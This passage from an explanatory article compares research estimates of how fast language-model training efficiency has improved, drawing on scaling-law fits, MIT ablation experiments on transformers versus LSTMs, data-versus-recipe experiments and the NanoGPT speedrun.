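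Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress had changed. They fitted separate rates before and after a cutoff year, using cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. The difference was slight for 2018, which is a reason for caution in attributing the 2017 result to the transformer, which appeared that year. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, though they said their test was too weak to rule out smaller ones. When they excluded transformers, they estimated a doubling time of 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so it is unclear whether the older types of model were improving at all.

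They also tried equations in which the exponents α and β could differ between models, so that newer methods could have steeper loss curves. The errors below are each version's lowest when predicting models left out of the fit.

| Version of the equation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Constant yearly rate (the preferred version) | 0.049 |
| Constant yearly rate, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.050 |
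| Constant yearly rate, with exponents that drift over time | 0.049 |
| Drifting exponents only | 0.063 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.063 |

Ho and colleagues write in their main text that all three alternatives with changing exponents performed about as well as the preferred version. Their figures support this for only two of them. The third, which has drifting exponents and no yearly rate, did about as badly as assuming no progress at all, so they left it out of their comparison of doubling times.

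The close result for separate transformer exponents matters most for the question of jumps. In that version, the transformer follows a different loss curve from its predecessors, so its advantage can grow with compute. This is hard to distinguish, using the data, from a version in which efficiency rises by the same percentage every year. None of the versions compared lets efficiency jump in a particular year, and the comparison leaves out the equation with the extra factor for transformers. These fits therefore can't show whether a history with jumps would have matched the data better.

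### Bias from developers' own choices

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that methods and budgets improved together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Whitfill (2025) identifies a further problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The equation Ho and colleagues use assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date, so it treats differences between their methods as noise. But developers can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use. If that decision depends on how good their methods are, the fit will overstate or understate the effects of compute and data.

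The bias can go either way. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data and understates algorithmic progress. If developers with better methods use less data because they can succeed with smaller datasets, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overstates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. When the true growth rate was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% if the correlation between the quality of methods and the size of datasets was 0.5, and 93% if it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

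One piece of evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. They estimated an exponent for data of about 0.04, but experiments that keep the method fixed find about 0.37. The growth rate of data efficiency is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, 2.7-fold a year would become about 1.12-fold. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and says that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues' own explanation is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the competing exponents are hard to tell apart.

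Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, calls this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review for the research organization Epoch AI. He also reports that Whitfill found a bug in the paper's code, which made little difference to the results. Updated data had a larger effect, leaving the central estimate at about threefold a year but widening the 95% interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The original interval, converted from months, was 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

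Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments in which researchers assign the method and the compute themselves. Another remedy is to find cases where something unrelated to the quality of a developer's methods changed how much compute the developer used.

### Faster estimates for recent models

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives a much higher estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. It measures capability by a model's score on the Intelligence Index, an average of many tests compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. For each of several scores, the paper identifies the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them.

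The slopes of the lines vary widely, with a median of 16-fold a year. A subjectively weighted average is about 60-fold a year, which means the compute requirement halves every two months. The author's overall estimate, which also draws on earlier research, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Trend lines fitted to a few models over a short period can exaggerate jumps, just as long averages hide them. Epoch AI notes that one score in the MIRI analysis implies that efficiency grew 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released only a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold a year (5^12). But the models came from different companies, which may have been equally far apart in efficiency for some time.

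Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is that training becomes ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, though he says he might answer differently on another day. The estimate covers all training, including the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Epoch AI's list of its work, *AI software progress*, showed no newer yearly rate among its items from then to September 2026.

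| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models before further training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3, later 1.5 to 64 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing language models, from 2023 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
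| Epoch AI | All training of language models, judged in 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

### Why the figures differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they measure performance differently. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and so deliberately excluded improvements from further training. The Intelligence Index uses tests on which such training can help a great deal. Some recent models also use far more compute on each answer, which isn't counted in their training compute. Developers can also tune models to popular tests. Ho thinks this makes the fastest estimates too high, but not by much, because models generalize to some extent.

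Catching up can also take less compute than being first. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of a language model called BERT and needed only 3% of its training compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. A fast rate of catching up may therefore be weak evidence of how fast a developer could improve without a better model to learn from.

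For language models too, the estimated rate of progress depends on the choice of target. Ho and colleagues drew simple lines through models that matched each of three earlier ones, and found that the compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's level of performance, every 5.9 months for GPT-2's and every 6.9 months for Gopher's. These estimates vary by a factor of 2.5 even though they use the same method and source of data.

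Ho gives one comparison that avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Given how scores on that test rise with compute in other GPT models, this implies that training efficiency improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, estimates about sixfold a year.

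The higher rates are hard to reconcile with what researchers changed. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, and that much of the rest came from a few older innovations whose advantage grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. Because developers kept training larger models, those older innovations could raise measured efficiency every year without any new ideas.

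## Experiments that test innovations one by one

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested this explanation by training small language models. They wanted to know which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. In their revised paper, they account for a 3,360-fold gain and attribute most of it to scale-dependent innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain varies with the amount of compute and usually grows with it. The first version, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930-fold, which still appears in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

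### Reverting one component at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component of a system to see how much it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for older ones, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered network could reach. That loss is poor, equivalent to narrowing the next token (a word or part of a word) to about 200 equally likely options.

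| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization formula | LayerNorm | 1.09-fold |
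| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

Normalization rescales the signals inside a network to keep training stable. Position encoding gives the network information about token order, and an activation function is a formula applied to the output of each unit. None of these changes helped as much as doubling compute would. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a method generally reported a much larger gain from it than later papers that used it for comparison.

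The gains overlap as well. The team built a transformer close to the 2017 original by reverting the normalization, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the older one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Multiplying all the gains since the LSTM predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

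Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so a mechanic who tested it that way would overestimate how much engines had improved. Anyone who adds up the claims of individual papers will likewise overestimate how much small refinements have contributed. But the size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33-fold figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7-fold.

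The team then added estimates from other research for innovations it hadn't tested. These were twofold for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only a few of their many specialized parts for each token, threefold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Together with the tested innovations, they bring the total gain at this small scale to about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain estimated from published results. Either that estimate is much too high, or the same innovations produce much larger gains in large models.

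### How the transformer's advantage grows

To see whether the gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs at many sizes. The transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each design, the researchers fitted the scaling law L(C) = E + A · C^(−α), with the floor E set to 1.9.

| Design | Exponent α | Coefficient A |
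|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Older-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

A larger exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows. To convert this into a compute-equivalent gain, suppose that a transformer uses compute C and an LSTM needs g times as much to reach the same loss:

A_T · C^(−α_T) = A_L · (gC)^(−α_L)

The subscripts stand for transformer and LSTM. Solving for g gives

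g = (A_L/A_T)^(1/α_L) · C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

For the older-style transformer, the exponent on C is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33. Its advantage over the LSTM is about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies that advantage by 10^0.33, or about 2.1. The same calculation for the modern transformer against the older-style one gives a factor of only about 1.1, so the later refinements helped by almost the same factor at every scale.

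Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute budget of a leading model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that moving from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, a better balance between model size and data gave a 3.7-fold gain, and smaller refinements gave a 2.6-fold gain. Together these multiply to roughly 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress, the better balance for 16% and the smaller refinements for 12%.

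Ho and colleagues attributed only about 20% of the gains to the transformer. But compute budgets rose over the years they studied, so if the transformer's advantage grows with compute, their constant yearly rate of progress could include much of that growth.

### Correcting the balance of model size and data

Training compute (C) is roughly 6ND, where N is the size of the model and D is the amount of training text, so a developer can use more compute to train a bigger model or to train on more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of the increase into the model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that this produced models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate a better balance. Their fitted formula implies that N should grow as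 about C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text, while Chinchilla's gives a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it in their own training runs. They assumed that DeepMind's formula for loss was right and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. Their equation gives a gain from switching of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18-fold at 10^24.

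The gain from Chinchilla comes from correcting a mistake, so its size depends on how closely developers had followed Kaplan's advice. It keeps growing only if they would have kept following that advice as the waste increased. The division of credit between the transformer and Chinchilla also depends partly on how developers are assumed to have divided their compute. The 352-fold figure for the transformer assumes that they did so as Kaplan recommended. If they had used Chinchilla's balance from the start, the transformer's gain would be about 1,300-fold (352 × 3.7), and Chinchilla would have added nothing.

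### Measured progress without new ideas

When gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one doubles with each tenfold rise in compute, roughly as the transformer's does, and leading developers increase their compute 4.1-fold each year. A 4.1-fold rise is 0.61 of a tenfold rise on a logarithmic scale, so the advantage grows by a factor of 2^0.61, or about 1.5, every year. After five years it is more than eight times as large, even if nobody has a new idea. A researcher who used the new method as the reference would find no progress over those five years.

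Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. Fast growth in efficiency relative to an old method is therefore not evidence that researchers are still finding better methods.

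*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), by the research organization Forethought, uses figures from the first version of the paper to consider what this means for developers whose budgets don't grow. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold with compute rising as it actually did, but 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. The corresponding doubling times are about 7 and 13 months. But Forethought adds that almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. A doubling time is therefore misleading for a fixed budget, because there was one large improvement and then very little.

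At still smaller scales, software may have improved more slowly than hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have made training only 20 times as efficient, compared with a 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law.

### One jump or a gradual gain

One argument for seeing the transformer as a jump is that this single design change, made in 2017, accounts for most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress "appears more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with long periods of refinement between rare architectural changes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay that draws on their paper, describes improvements to the core learning algorithm as "the Transformer itself, plus another maybe 10× since 2018".

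Forethought reports that the first version of the paper put the transformer's advantage at about 91-fold at the level of compute its inventors used. At Gundlach and colleagues' revised average of 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023, a 91-fold gain takes about six years. If it all came within one year, the transformer was about five years ahead of trend, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But that average includes the transformer's own contribution, so it would be fairer to compare the gain with the rate of progress before 2017. That rate can't be estimated from these experiments because they didn't test the innovations that went into LSTMs. If LSTMs were barely improving, which is consistent with Ho and colleagues' data, the transformer was much more than five years ahead.

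The gain from the transformer was arguably gradual. Nobody in 2017 trained language models on 2023 budgets, so nobody then got its full benefit. The benefit grew with budgets, and a developer who had stayed at 10^15 FLOP would have gained about sixfold and then almost nothing. MIT FutureTech, the lab that produced the paper, emphasizes this side of the result, saying that apparent algorithmic progress may be "driven by compute scaling rather than many incremental innovations".

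Both descriptions fit the same curves, because the transformer brought an immediate gain and also a lasting change in the rate of progress, which continued for as long as compute kept growing. The size of the immediate gain depended on how much compute researchers were using when they first tried it. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody discovered the transformer until 2026. Even a badly built version would then be an obvious improvement on the LSTM, perhaps 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. The same idea would have caused a far larger jump simply because it came later. The transformer's gains arrived over years because researchers found it while compute budgets were still fairly small. If everyone overlooks a scale-dependent idea for a decade, its gains could arrive more suddenly.

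With only two clear examples, it is hard to say how often such ideas turn up. Commenting on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post about the paper, one reader argued that software improvements alone would bring little further progress, since everything except the two scale-dependent changes had been minor. Another drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if two changes produced 91% of the progress (the figure for 2025 budgets in the paper's first version), nobody knows what a third might do.

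Mixture-of-experts networks may already be the third innovation with large gains that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume that these networks are twice as efficient at every scale. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the advantage grew with compute. A commenter on the forum post cited threefold to sixfold gains from a further study and argued that many comparisons are unfair to mixture-of-experts networks, which need more text for each active parameter than ordinary transformers. These figures vary too much to settle the size of the gain. If it does grow with scale, the transformer's share of progress is below 72%, and large scale-dependent gains are less rare than the paper implies.

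### How much depends on extrapolation

No one has trained an LSTM anywhere near the scale at which these estimates apply. The largest LSTM runs in the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which describes the paper as "heroically extrapolating" its results. To match a modern transformer trained on the 2023 budget, an LSTM would need 3,360 times that budget, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run used.

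Small errors in the exponents have a large effect over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25%. When they kept the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they had real measurements, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the equation alone, which also shifts the curve within the measured range, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case, so the order of importance is much better established than the 3,360-fold total.

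The exponents fit the measurements closely, with margins of error of at most 0.001. A bigger worry is that the team may not have trained the LSTMs as well as possible. It tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer ones at every scale. But it had little earlier research on scaling LSTMs to guide it, whereas the field has spent years learning how to scale transformers. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. They cite stochastic gradient descent as a precedent. Researchers long considered it inferior for training transformers, but a 2025 study found that it nearly matched the usual optimizer when it processed very few examples at a time.

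Earlier research gives mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who also found that transformers had a steeper scaling curve than LSTMs, in their case for speech models. Another study they cite compared several machine translation designs, including an LSTM-transformer hybrid, and found little difference in how fast the designs improved with more data.

The team ran no experiments on data, so better training text could explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap between its total and that of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI gives a more direct reason to think scale-dependence isn't the whole explanation. In the year before its February 2026 review, AI capabilities improved although training compute grew little, which a method whose advantage increases only with compute can't explain.

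### An earlier set of experiments

Six months before the MIT paper, a group at the University of Chicago tried to separate the two kinds of innovation. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added one change at a time to a basic version and counted the training steps needed to match the basic version's final loss. A gain below 1 in the table means the change made training less efficient.

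| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three of the above | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention runs the transformer's attention calculations faster on graphics processors. It hardly reduces FLOP, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some intermediate results, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

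Sanderson and colleagues classify layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention as compute-independent, and the two more efficient forms of attention as compute-dependent. They contrast the 3.5-fold combined gain from the compute-independent changes with a 20- to 50-fold gain from the transformer. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article about the study, co-author Josephson (2025) gives a wider range of 10- to 50-fold for the transformer and guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

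The contrast agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' result, but the experiments don't establish it. Sanderson and colleagues didn't train an LSTM for comparison, and took the transformer's gain from the training compute reported in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The combined benefit of the supposedly independent changes also fell by about half, from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold, when the model roughly doubled in size. Two model sizes are too few to tell whether that decline would continue.

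The results for sparse attention are also inconsistent. In the larger model it reached a loss of 3.418, clearly better than the basic version's 3.542. By the paper's definition, that should mean a gain of at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96. The gains barely overlapped, which is the only finding that bears on Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. In the smaller model, multiplying the three separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.65-fold, close to the measured 3.48-fold, so the severe overlap in the MIT experiments may be specific to the components tested there.

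### Can small experiments reveal large gains?

Josephson argues that the biggest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, because they can look useless or harmful in small tests. If so, sudden gains should be rare outside the richest companies, and nobody could make many of them quickly without more hardware.

Tom Davidson had already disputed the premise in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He says researchers may not need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, because they can extrapolate from smaller ones. He adds that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there is enough compute for fewer experiments near that size than there was ten years ago. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign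 that it did. Josephson calls this a fair point but replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now run on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than independent researchers can use.

Gundlach and colleagues' findings weaken Davidson's argument from the steady pace of progress. Measured efficiency can keep rising at the same rate while researchers discover less and less, if budgets grow and an older innovation becomes more valuable with scale. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* made much the same point, suggesting that larger budgets may be the only reason the pace has stayed steady.

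Davidson's claim about extrapolation is stronger. Another commenter on that post noted that the transformer, mixture-of-experts networks and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose final experiments used around 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than the largest training runs of 2025. The commenter argued that the key question is whether researchers can use careful small tests to predict a gain at large scale, even if the gain in those tests is slight.

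Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran their final set of experiments in three days on eight graphics processors of a type released in 2017, and the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer was already visible. Their estimate of a 352-fold gain depends on extrapolating from these experiments. If the extrapolation is sound, a researcher with a modest budget could have forecast most of the transformer's later advantage by training both designs at several sizes.

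## Old models rebuilt with newer recipes and data

The MIT team ran no experiments on data, so its results don't show how much progress came from better training text. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that measures this directly. They trained many small models, each combining one year's training recipe with another year's dataset. A training recipe is the set of choices a developer makes in training a model, such as network design, optimizer and learning rate.

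### Seven recipes and seven datasets

The researchers chose one openly published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The first recipe is GPT-2's and the last is from OLMo-2, a fully open model. The first dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, comes from much larger web scrapes and much more elaborate filtering. The researchers trained all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP and drew scaling curves using budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They also looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text for each combination.

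Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different texts, so they scored each model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They then calculated compute-equivalent gains over the 2019 version. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain (1.51-fold a year), and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold a year) over the same period.

The researchers measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold. They still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores across the 49 combinations. That figure is for scores at a single budget, with one training run per combination. Measured in compute, the gains overlap a good deal, like the components in the MIT ablations.

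The 3.7-fold figure also leaves out the two changes that mattered most in the MIT experiments. It excludes the switch to transformers because even the oldest recipe uses one, and it excludes the correction of Kaplan's rule because each combination gets its own best balance of model size and text. The remaining gains are similar in kind and size to the smaller refinements that Gundlach and colleagues estimated at 2.6-fold.

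The researchers warn that their runs may be too small to reveal some gains. The largest used less than a thousandth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues take as a leading budget for 2023. Many changes to recipes keep big training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, so they hardly matter at 10^19 FLOP. The researchers think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable. Better data may also matter less in large models, which may do better with more text of lower average quality, whereas small models have little capacity to waste on poor text. Both effects would narrow the lead of data over recipes as models grow.

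The yearly series is too noisy to show when any jumps occurred. At 10^19 FLOP, GPT-NeoX's recipe did worse than GPT-2's, although it did better at smaller budgets. Training on the Pile, which draws on 22 sources including patents and medical papers, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. The Pile's variety probably helps little on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so a different set of tests could rank the datasets differently.

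### Is it the data, or how developers use it?

An AI researcher had argued in August 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data, and had proposed an experiment much like this one. The researcher's main example was Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that scored far higher than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 with a nearly identical design and training setup. The researcher claimed that developers increasingly train on material that resembles the tests, including questions and worked answers that they pay experts to write, but admitted that the argument rested on experience in the field and not on detailed measurements.

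The 12.0-fold gain supports the general claim but is weak evidence about expert-written material. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same public scrape of the web, so their improvement comes mainly from filtering. Researchers can improve filters by trial and error, training small models on differently filtered text and keeping whatever works best. This progress doesn't need a single insight, though a much better dataset can still be released all at once.

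In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) is more skeptical about gains from data quality. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, matched the smallest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, with about a tenth as many training tokens. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text around ten times, while Karpathy never repeated text. Gundlach suspects that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently on a larger dataset of the same quality. He estimates that better quality alone gave perhaps a two- to fourfold gain.

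His objection applies less to the experiment with 49 combinations. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText would have been large enough without repetition. But he also cautions that text filtered for educational value may be closer to the test questions without being better for training in general, and that does apply to this experiment.

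### The NanoGPT speedrun

A yearly comparison can't show whether a recipe improved through one large change or many small ones. The best public record of individual steps is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest run by the researcher Keller Jordan. Contestants race to train a small language model, originally the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 processors. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) let contestants change almost anything except the text, so the contest isolates the effect of the recipe.

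METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a further cut from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or about 3%.

Jordan's list gives times for the first 21 records, starting with the 45-minute baseline. These were the five largest steps among them.

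| Record | Date | Main changes | Speedup over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | October 14, 2024 | New activation function, normalization inside attention, two other changes | 1.47-fold |
| 2 | June 6, 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 1.43-fold |
| 12 | November 19, 2024 | FlexAttention, a software tool for faster attention, with a much longer context | 1.43-fold |
| 9 | November 6, 2024 | Extra connections between layers, two training adjustments | 1.32-fold |
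| 3 | October 4, 2024 | Muon optimizer | 1.26-fold |

Together, these five steps gave a fivefold speedup, a little under half of the 31-fold total on a logarithmic scale. The other 15 steps in the list ranged from 2% to 16%. The next 56 records, up to March 2026, gave only about a 2.1-fold speedup combined, or 1.3% each on average. For a typical phase of 2025, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that each saved an estimated half a second to four seconds.

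A few steps contributed much more than the rest, but no single one dominated. The largest combined four separate changes and still accounts for only about 11% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The clearest case of a new idea is Muon, which adjusts each update to the network so that the update is about equally large in every direction. Muon brought a 1.26-fold speedup when it was first used. Improvements to Muon in two later records, including spreading its extra calculations across the processors, raised the combined gain to about 1.6-fold. Developers later adopted Muon for large models such as Kimi K2.

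The big steps also required little originality. METR's analysis sorted the records, with help from an AI model, by how obvious each idea was and where it came from. Ideas in the "shallow" and "moderate" categories, such as tuning settings or adapting a known technique, account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold total. By origin, imported techniques gave 6.7-fold, adapted ones 3.0-fold and ideas invented for the speedrun, including Muon, only 1.6-fold. The categories depend on judgment, but the pattern makes sense because the baseline followed an old design, so contestants could begin by adding improvements others had already published. Invention became more common later, when the remaining gains were small.

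The gains varied much more in timing than in size. After the second record, nobody set another for four months. Then, in the autumn of 2024, ten records in less than seven weeks cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 5.03. No single record cut it by more than a factor of 1.5. This fits Christiano's view that progress on a neglected problem can jump when people start putting effort into it.

### Why the speedrun gained so much more

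The speedrun's 31-fold speedup in under two years is much larger than the 3.7-fold gain from six years of better recipes, partly because tuning the learning rate counted as progress in the speedrun, whereas the researchers who compared recipes tuned it for the older ones too. Speedrun contestants also fit every detail to one model size, one collection of text and one target loss. In addition, they used Muon and other recent methods that may be missing from the published recipes.

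Gundlach estimates that nearly all the speedup came from using fewer FLOP, and that software running the same operations faster contributed only about 1.1-fold. According to Jordan, the winning run by early 2025 needed 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for the baseline.

Gundlach estimates that the training of GPT-2-style models improved about 1.6-fold a year over the longer period from 2019 to 2026, excluding gains from data. That is still faster than the 1.24-fold a year from published recipes. He found no speedrun innovation whose advantage clearly grows with scale, and he suspects that some of these innovations work only at one size.

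Jordan agrees that some of the methods probably won't scale, but he got an encouraging result when he scaled the October 18, 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, while Karpathy's replication cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The small model's records from the same day were 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the baseline, so much of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in size, although the two comparisons use different measures.

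The speedrun record contains only successes. Nobody knows how many ideas contestants tried and dropped, so the record shows how large the useful steps were but not how hard they were to find.

### The parts of a modern model

Leading models combine many more changes than any of these experiments tested. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The list covers only the main phase of training. Eight of the innovations concern the network's architecture, and nine are ways of spreading training across many processors. The 36 innovations date from 2014 to 2024, with at least one in every year from 2017 on.

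For each of the 36 innovations, Barnett estimated the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no compute, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model.

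These figures are mixed evidence for Josephson's claim that the biggest advances need large amounts of compute to develop. Only one of the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues found most important took a large amount of compute to discover. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight processors. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla used about 10^23, roughly 2,600 times as much.

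Barnett counts only published experiments, so he misses failed attempts and most of the later work that confirmed a method at large scale. His list of 36 innovations shows that many people contributed to a modern model, but he doesn't estimate how much each innovation helped, so one may matter more than the other 35 combined.

### The dispute over the total

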